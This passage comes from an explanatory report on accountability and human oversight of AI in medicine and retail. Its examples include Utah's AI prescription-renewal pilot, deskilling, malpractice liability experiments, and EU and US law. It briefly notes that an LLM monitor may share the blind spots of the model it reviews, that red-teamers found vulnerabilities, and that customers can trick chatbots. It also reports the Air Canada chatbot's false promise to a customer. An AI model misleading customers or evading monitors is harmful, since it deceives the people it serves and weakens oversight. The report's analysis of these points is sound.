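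Finally, the tested cases have to resemble later ones. The first people to try an AI prescription service may be younger or healthier than those who follow. Repeat patients add less information than new ones because they may bring the same problem each time. And 250 renewals in a drug group may include only two or three for its least common drug, too few to judge how well the AI handles that drug.

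### The licensing board and the missing records

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It warned that unless a clinician reassessed patients at each refill, they could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Its main reason was that a physician still reviewed every renewal. It also said that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and it reminded the board that its role was advisory. Eleven of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. The state and the board have since set up a working group.

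The state's answer holds for phase one, but full review was always meant to be temporary. The ACP acknowledged in its letter that physicians were reviewing the renewals, but objected to letting an AI approve them later without a physician's review at the time. The state promised that Doctronic would have to show "consistent safety" before moving beyond phase one, but it didn't define the term.

Another dispute concerns what the AI can see. Surescripts shows which medicines a patient has received. It does not reliably show kidney results, blood pressure readings or a note that a specialist has stopped a drug. In its May memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered three options:

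- require Doctronic to obtain the patient's full health record or, failing that, provide a free telehealth appointment;
- require it to recommend one of these, and record the patient's reason for declining;
- leave the rules unchanged.

The office recommended the second option. It argued that a strict requirement would shut out many of the people the pilot is meant to help, since about 22 percent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Running out of medicine is dangerous too. The office also pointed out that ordinary renewals often involve little information. Doctors covering for colleagues work through queues of requests, and Utah pharmacists may give an emergency refill from their own records.

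These are good arguments against comparing the AI with an ideal doctor. But the memo concedes that a full record is most useful in long-term treatment, which is the pilot's whole purpose. It plays down this problem by saying that the drug list already leaves out the medicines for which the record matters most. That is hard to reconcile with its later proposals for four drugs on the list. Under these proposals, the AI could renew apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel only with recent laboratory results, and patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone would need a blood test.

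Phase one may not settle the question, because the reviewing physician may have the same incomplete information as the AI. Both would then miss the same kidney result, and the renewal would count as an agreement. The state could test this by obtaining full records for a random sample of consenting patients and asking physicians to decide those cases again. If many decisions changed, the stricter requirement would be justified.

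The patient's doctor is not a dependable safeguard either. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic does not alert the doctor who first prescribed the drug and relies on patients to mention the renewal. It does send the information to Surescripts, where a connected doctor can find it. Stanford Law School's summary adds that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups. The contract preserves some of those visits by limiting how many times a patient can renew before seeing a clinician.

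### Doctronic's liability terms

Utah's agreement relaxes the state's enforcement but leaves patients free to sue. But according to the May memo, Doctronic's terms of service contained a clause saying that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", a denial that its services create a doctor–patient relationship, and a cap on damages of $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and exempting the pilot's renewals from the other two.

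According to the current FAQ, companies in the programme may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and must either carry insurance for AI-related malpractice or have the means to pay claims. The FAQ also describes the physician named on each prescription as the accountable practitioner. However, once physicians stop approving each case, the named doctor could be someone who never saw the patient's request and who, under the signed contract, faces no state discipline for it.

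A patient could still sue the doctor or Doctronic, but the outcome would be uncertain. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Stanford law professor Michelle Mello says courts have not worked out whether the company behind such an AI has the responsibility a prescribing doctor normally has, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet". Doctronic says its malpractice policy covers its AI.

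### Checks that continue after launch

An AI that passed its early reviews can get worse when its developers update the software, different patients start using it or medical guidelines change. Doctronic's monthly reports to the state include how many requests the AI accepted and refused. Breaking these down by drug group would make such *drift* easier to see. If the approval rate for blood thinners jumps from 60 to 80 percent in a month, someone should find out whether the patients have changed or the AI has started approving requests it should refuse. Before releasing each update, the company can also test it on a fixed set of cases with known answers.

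Reviewing a random sample is much better at finding common errors than rare ones. Suppose the AI handles 2,000 renewals a month and physicians review 5 percent of them, the minimum in phase three. If 0.24 percent of renewals contain a serious error, there will be about five such errors a month, but the sample of 100 will include any of them only about once every five months. If a bad update raises the rate to 2 percent, a month's sample has an 87 percent chance of including at least one. The company would be more likely to catch serious errors if it reviewed more renewals of high-risk drugs and more cases in the weeks after an update, while keeping part of the sample random.

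Doctronic also plans to have a language model review every interaction, including those that physicians never see. But a model similar to the one it reviews may miss the same problems, as Anthropic found when it gave its AI shopkeeper an AI manager. Ordinary cases also won't show how the system responds to someone trying to trick it. An outside team that attacked Doctronic's system found potential vulnerabilities, although the state concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

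Somebody must also be able to stop the system immediately. The contract lets the state end the pilot, but it does not name a person at Doctronic who must halt renewals when something looks wrong. It also requires the company to report patient harm but sets no deadline. A fault that starts just after one monthly report could affect 2,000 renewals before the next. The person on duty should be allowed to stop the AI on suspicion, because a false alarm does little harm if physicians can take over the queue.

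Returning to full review depends on keeping enough physicians. At 2,000 renewals a month and five minutes each, replacing the AI would take them about five and a half hours a day. A company that has let its reviewers go cannot return to full review, even if its contract requires it.

### Loss of skill

The physicians who take over must still be good at the work. The best-known evidence that AI can erode clinical skill comes from Poland. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their four centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 to spot growths in the bowel. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the doctors used the AI.

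The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 percent) and 145 of 648 after (22.4 percent). The difference of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

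The decline is unlikely to be due to chance, but the AI may not have caused all of it. The study had no comparison centres working without AI over the same period, so other changes could have contributed. For example, the doctors' workload rose from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including 734 with AI, and tired doctors may miss more.

It is also odd that doctors using AI found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, fewer than they had found unaided before it was introduced. Randomised trials usually show the opposite. Hassan and colleagues pooled 21 of them in 2023 and found that doctors detected adenomas in 44 percent of patients when they used AI and 36 percent when they did not. Either this AI helped less than most, or something about the patients or the working conditions in Poland had changed.

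Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got into the habit of waiting for the AI to mark a growth, and searched less actively when it was off. The readers in the British mammography study likewise looked at images slightly less actively with AI. A habit might disappear after a few days of unaided work, whereas a lost skill would need retraining. To tell which it is, researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then test everyone without it, once immediately and again a few weeks later. Trainees would need a separate study, because someone who has always had AI may never develop the skill.

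Regular practice without AI is a sensible precaution in the meantime, and in some jobs it takes little time. A physician could decide 20 renewals a month from the patients' records, without seeing the AI's recommendations, in less than two hours. These decisions would also serve as blind second readings and show how well the physician does unaided.

If AI raises adenoma detection in colonoscopy from 36 to 44 percent, as in the pooled trials, then when doctors practise without it, about eight in every 100 patients would leave with an adenoma that the doctor could have found with AI. Doctors could practise searching on recorded examinations without putting patients at risk, but they could not practise handling the instrument that way.

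## Who answers for the outcome

In a staged release, human review is a safeguard that an organisation can reduce once the AI has proved accurate enough. Some physicians object that accountability is also a reason to have a person decide, because somebody must answer to the patient for the result.

### Reasons beyond accuracy

The physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman argue that when treatment departs from the guidelines, a person must take the risk and answer for it. Their commentary in Annals of Internal Medicine is summarised in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). They accept that AI can already match or beat doctors at some tasks, such as diagnosing written cases, but are concerned with what to do after the diagnosis. Of two patients with the same cancer, one may want to live as long as possible and the other may want to stay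 out of hospital. Many patients also have several illnesses or difficult home lives, unlike the people in clinical trials, so the right treatment for them may differ from what the guidelines recommend.

They also argue that a clinician who must answer for the result and expects to see the patient again weighs the options differently from a system with nothing at stake. That is plausible, but a stake can also distort a decision. A doctor who fears a lawsuit may order a scan the patient doesn't need, and Medicare's WISeR contractors benefit from refusals.

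Parsons and Rodman add that ownership "is real only when the clinician still reasons about the decision", a condition many reviewers would not meet. A physician who approves 120 renewals an hour owns those decisions only nominally.

A second argument comes from informed consent. Under *Canterbury v. Spence*, a 1972 US court decision, a doctor must tell patients what a reasonable person would want to know before agreeing to treatment. Rodriguez (2026), in *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, argues that this includes an AI's part in the judgement. Courts already treat it as relevant when a different surgeon operates, a trainee takes part or an outside firm reads a scan. Rodriguez proposes requiring doctors to tell patients when an AI goes from being a background tool to playing a meaningful part in a diagnosis or treatment decision.

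This is an argument for disclosure more than for human final judgement. Rodriguez's rule would not give patients a veto over AI or a right to a human-only service, and a well-informed patient might prefer the AI. But the argument counts against nominal review, because a doctor's signature on a report leads the patient to believe that a doctor formed a view. The ACP also leans towards disclosure, according to epocrates.

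The objection to both arguments is that human involvement harms patients if it makes decisions worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists studies in which language models did better than physicians at gathering information, diagnosing and choosing tests. In the invented renewal example, a physician's review added 88 wrong decisions in 10,000. It would be hard to justify those errors to the patients on the grounds that a doctor could be held responsible.

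An institution can answer for results too. A hospital can pay compensation, publish its error rates and fix a fault for every later patient, which a single doctor usually cannot do. But so many people contribute to an institution's decision that each can blame somebody else. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls this the "problem of many hands".

The reply is convincing when a question has a right answer, such as whether a scan shows bleeding. It is much weaker when the answer depends on what the patient wants, because then there is no measure of accuracy that a clinician's involvement could lower. A health service could let an AI read the scan and still have a clinician discuss treatment with the patient. Even reading scans involves a value judgement, since somebody has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable for each bleed found. A hospital can make that choice once, openly, without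 having a doctor check every scan.

### The moral crumple zone

The person blamed for an outcome may have had little control over it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* protects the technology's reputation instead of the operator, because the blame falls on the nearest person.

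One example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water drained out through a valve that had stuck open. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators relied on an indirect reading, which was wrong. They thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, and part of the reactor core melted. Early headlines blamed human error, but other people had designed the control room, and managers had ignored problems with the plant's filters.

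In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft where they mainly monitored the automation. They reacted wrongly, and the plane crashed less than five minutes later, killing 228 people. News reports focused on the pilots, though Airbus knew the sensors could freeze and had begun replacing them on other planes.

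Elish also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s, a software error made the Therac-25 radiation machine give patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had not delivered the dose. The blame fell on the manufacturer. The technicians could not have known about the overdoses, and by the time the press reported the accidents, investigators had spent months looking for the cause.

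A physician with 30 seconds per renewal is more like the Three Mile Island operators than the Therac-25 technicians. The physician can refuse a renewal, so if the patient is harmed, anyone can say that they should have refused. But the kidney result may be in another system, and a manager may have set the pace, even though only the physician's name is on the prescription.

Some of the blame may still be fair. A physician is partly responsible if they chose not to open laboratory results that were available, or if they claim to have reviewed a file they never opened. But the person closest to the decision does not always take the blame. Cigna's doctors reportedly signed refusals within seconds, yet the patients sued the insurer. The facts came out after an investigation of the whole process, as with Therac-25, and there was no single accident to blame on one doctor.

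Planted errors could help divide the blame when a physician misses a real one. If careful physicians working at the same pace catch only 20 percent of the planted errors, the miss is better evidence against the schedule than against the physician.

### Malpractice and the standard of care

Elish writes about public blame, but courts apply their own tests. In the United States and Germany, a patient who sues for malpractice generally must prove that the clinician owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused the injury. Whether there was a breach depends on the *standard of care*, which traditionally meant the skill and knowledge that other physicians normally use. In some US states, the standard is now what a reasonable physician would have done.

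A clinician can face consequences for following wrong AI advice or for rejecting correct AI advice. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes a doctor who examines a lump in a patient's thyroid and thinks it is a harmless cyst, while an AI flags it as probably cancer. If the doctor follows the AI, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor overrules it, they have to document and justify the decision, and may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the AI was right.

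Few courts have ruled on such cases, so the best evidence of how they might rule comes from experiments. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked US adults to imagine they were jurors. An AI recommended either the standard dose or an unusual dose of a drug for ovarian cancer, and the physician then gave one or the other. The patient always came to harm. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

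Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added German participants. German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so the researchers included physicians as well as members of the public. The table shows average ratings, where a higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

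| Dose the physician gave | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 (1,356) | US adults, 2023 (1,202) | German adults (1,358) | German physicians (248) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Other dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | Same dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Unusual | Other dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In 2020, following the AI's advice raised a physician's rating by 1.22 points, whether the dose was standard or unusual. A physician who rejected unusual AI advice and gave the standard dose was rated no higher than one who followed it, although legal scholars had worried that doctors would be punished for following such advice.

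By 2023, the AI's support made a difference of only 0.42 points among US participants. People may have become less impressed by AI, but the samples may also differ, because the researchers excluded about a third of participants in the first study and nearly half in the second, mostly for failing checks. Among German physicians, the AI's support made a clear difference only when the doctor gave the unusual dose.

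These ratings assume that the patient has already come to harm. Tobia and colleagues point out that a physician's overall legal risk also depends on how likely harm is:

legal risk = chance of harm × chance of being held liable if harm occurs

Suppose a physician thinks the AI is wrong. Following its advice has a 10 percent chance of causing harm and, if it does, a 30 percent chance of liability, so the overall risk of liability is 3 percent. Overruling it has a 4 percent chance of causing harm and, if it does, a 50 percent chance of liability, so the overall risk is 2 percent. The physician is legally safer overruling the AI, even though jurors would judge that decision more harshly if it caused harm.

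### Radiologists who miss what the AI found

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested a more common kind of case. In their 2025 experiment, described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public judged radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used an AI, whether the AI had found the problem and whether participants learned how often the AI was wrong. These are the results for the brain bleed:

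| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned its error rate | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance, so it is unclear whether it helps a radiologist's defence when the AI makes the same mistake. It is much clearer that the defence suffers when the AI was right.

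The error rate in the third row was the *false omission rate*, the share of scans cleared by the AI that contain a problem. Bernstein thinks such figures help because people otherwise expect AI to be perfect, and become more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it once they know it isn't. But in the third row the radiologist had agreed with the AI. Participants may instead have seen the low error rate and concluded that a bleed missed by such a good system must have been hard to see.

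In a second experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people judged a radiologist who had overlooked a brain bleed that the AI correctly flagged. The share who sided with the patient was 74.7 percent when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result in view, and 52.9 percent when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference was about 11 to 33 percentage points.

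Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading scans twice takes longer but should reduce liability. Double reading might not protect patients, however, because answering before seeing the AI did not improve accuracy overall in the trials of cognitive forcing. A hospital could therefore adopt it mainly to look careful.

In all these experiments, people read a short summary on their own. Real jurors hear opposing experts and argue with each other, and most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury. If radiologists believe the results anyway, they have a reason to accept doubtful flags, particularly where the hospital keeps a permanent record of the AI's marks. They would then accept more AI errors and send more healthy patients for further tests.

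### What hospitals and developers answer for

US hospitals are generally liable for their employees' negligence, but many doctors who work in hospitals are contractors. In many states, hospitals also have duties of their own, such as choosing competent staff and supervising care. A hospital could breach those duties by buying an AI system without checking that it works on the hospital's patients, by giving reviewers too little time or by ignoring signs that the system's accuracy is falling. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors* reports a similar argument from researchers who want health organisations to provide training, feedback and support instead of leaving each physician to work out when to trust an AI.

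Legal risk may discourage hospitals from testing their reviewers. If a hospital plants errors and finds that its physicians miss most of them, a patient's lawyer may be able to obtain that result. But not testing is a poor defence. The FTC's complaint against Rite Aid included the company's failure to test its facial recognition system.

Radiologists disagree about how far developers should share responsibility. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41 percent expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41 percent favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

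EU law is about to make the developer's liability clearer. The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, which was uncertain under the 1985 directive. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can order the developer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect if one is likely but excessively difficult to prove because the technology is complex.

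The developer's liability to the patient stays the same even if someone else also made a mistake. If a defective AI recommends the wrong tablet and a hurried physician approves it, the patient can still claim full compensation from the developer. This limits the moral crumple zone, at least in court, although the developer may then try to recover part of the money from the hospital.

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A wrong answer does not by itself prove a defect, because nobody can expect a mammography AI to find every cancer. A developer may argue that it instructed clinicians to check each result. A patient could answer that automation bias is well known, so the developer should have expected clinicians to miss errors. Courts have not yet decided between these arguments.

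The directive covers death, injury and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial losses, so a seller who loses income because a marketplace wrongly suspended her cannot claim under it. If an AI leaves hazelnuts off a yoghurt label and a customer has an allergic reaction, the customer can claim. The customer does not need to show that the AI was defective, because yoghurt with an undeclared allergen is almost certainly a defective product. The yoghurt maker would have to pay, and could then pursue the software supplier under their contract.

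US law leaves more of this to individual states, and courts have not settled when medical software counts as a product. The dispute over Doctronic's attempt to disclaim malpractice liability showed that contract terms also matter.

### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets out duties that apply before anything goes wrong. Article 14 requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, notice malfunctions, decide not to use the result and stop the system safely. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, a check that was missing when Rite Aid's staff acted on alerts.

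Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). They must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it becomes dangerous (Steptoe, *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems*, 2024). These duties resemble the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, though "support" does not clearly guarantee a reviewer enough time.

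Article 14 also names automation bias, which is unusual for a law, and requires developers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on developers does not adequately address causes such as the system's design and the setting where people use it. Awareness alone may not help much, since wrong advice misled the physicians in Pakistan despite their training in AI.

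The EU has postponed these duties. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 applies them from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed areas, such as employment and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason is that the technical standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, notes that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026.

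Most of the retail decisions in the earlier sections fall outside the high-risk rules. An AI that assesses a shopper's creditworthiness or screens job applicants is generally high-risk, but one that orders yoghurt, sets a jacket's price or suspends a seller normally isn't. For those decisions, people have to rely on other laws, such as Article 22 of the GDPR.

Patients may also get less information than borrowers. Article 26 requires organisations to tell people when a high-risk system in one of the listed areas helps make a decision about them. That duty does not cover AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a medical device, so it would not require a hospital to tell a woman that AI had helped read her mammogram. Rodriguez's proposed rule would require the hospital to tell her.

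Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, points out that the Act does not settle how clinicians, developers and institutions share responsibility for a wrong diagnosis. The Act can still affect who pays, because under the Product Liability Directive a court presumes a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm that occurred. Once Article 14 applies to medical devices, a patient could use the absence of a working override as evidence against the developer.

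### When US software escapes device rules

In the United States, whether software needs regulatory review depends partly on whether a clinician can check its recommendations. Federal law excludes some decision-support software from the rules for medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces those rules, revised its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026.

To qualify, the software must give its recommendations to a health professional and must not analyse medical images. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software. A program that suggests renewing a blood pressure tablet, and shows the guideline and kidney result behind the suggestion, might qualify. A mammography AI would not, because it analyses images. An AI that renews prescriptions by itself would not qualify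 either, because no professional receives a recommendation to review.

The 2026 guidance is more relaxed than the previous version about software that offers a single recommendation. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Urgent decisions are still a problem for developers, because a professional may not have time to review the basis for the recommendation.

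The test concerns what the software makes possible, not what happens in a particular clinic. A program can qualify because it displays its reasons clearly, even if a hospital then gives physicians only 30 seconds to read them. By then, the clinician's supposed review has replaced some of the testing a regulator might have required. Green describes this loophole, and the FDA guidance has no equivalent of the draft EU rule that would require drug manufacturers to monitor their reviewers' performance.

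### A chatbot's promise

Retail disputes are more often about money than injury, and usually no employee has seen the decision beforehand. The best-known ruling on such a case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page that said the discount was not available after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets, and the airline refused the discount.

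Air Canada argued that it was not liable for its chatbot's statements. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

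The decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada provided little evidence in its defence. The customer must also have reasonably relied on the statement, so someone who tricks a chatbot into offering a €500 coffee machine for €1 would have a much weaker case. But under the tribunal's reasoning, a company cannot rely on its customers to catch the AI's mistakes. There is also no employee to take the blame as a crumple zone, since the company made the promise through its own software.

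Before launching an AI, an organisation can write down who is responsible for what. The table shows this for a radiologist who overlooks a bleed that the AI flagged, and for a shop whose chatbot promises a refund that its policy does not allow.

| | Brain scan | Refund |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rule | The developer and hospital set the threshold for a flag, and the hospital decides how radiologists use the AI | The shop writes the refund policy, within consumer law, and decides what the chatbot may promise |
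| Who decides | The radiologist, who can reject the flag | The chatbot, at the moment it answers the customer |
| Who can stop the system | A named manager at the hospital, on the radiologists' advice, or the regulator if the fault affects other hospitals | A named customer service manager, with a deputy at night and at weekends |
| Who pays | The radiologist's or hospital's insurer if the radiologist was negligent. The developer probably pays nothing, because the AI was right | The shop, if the customer reasonably relied on the promise. It may recover the money from the software supplier if their contract allows |
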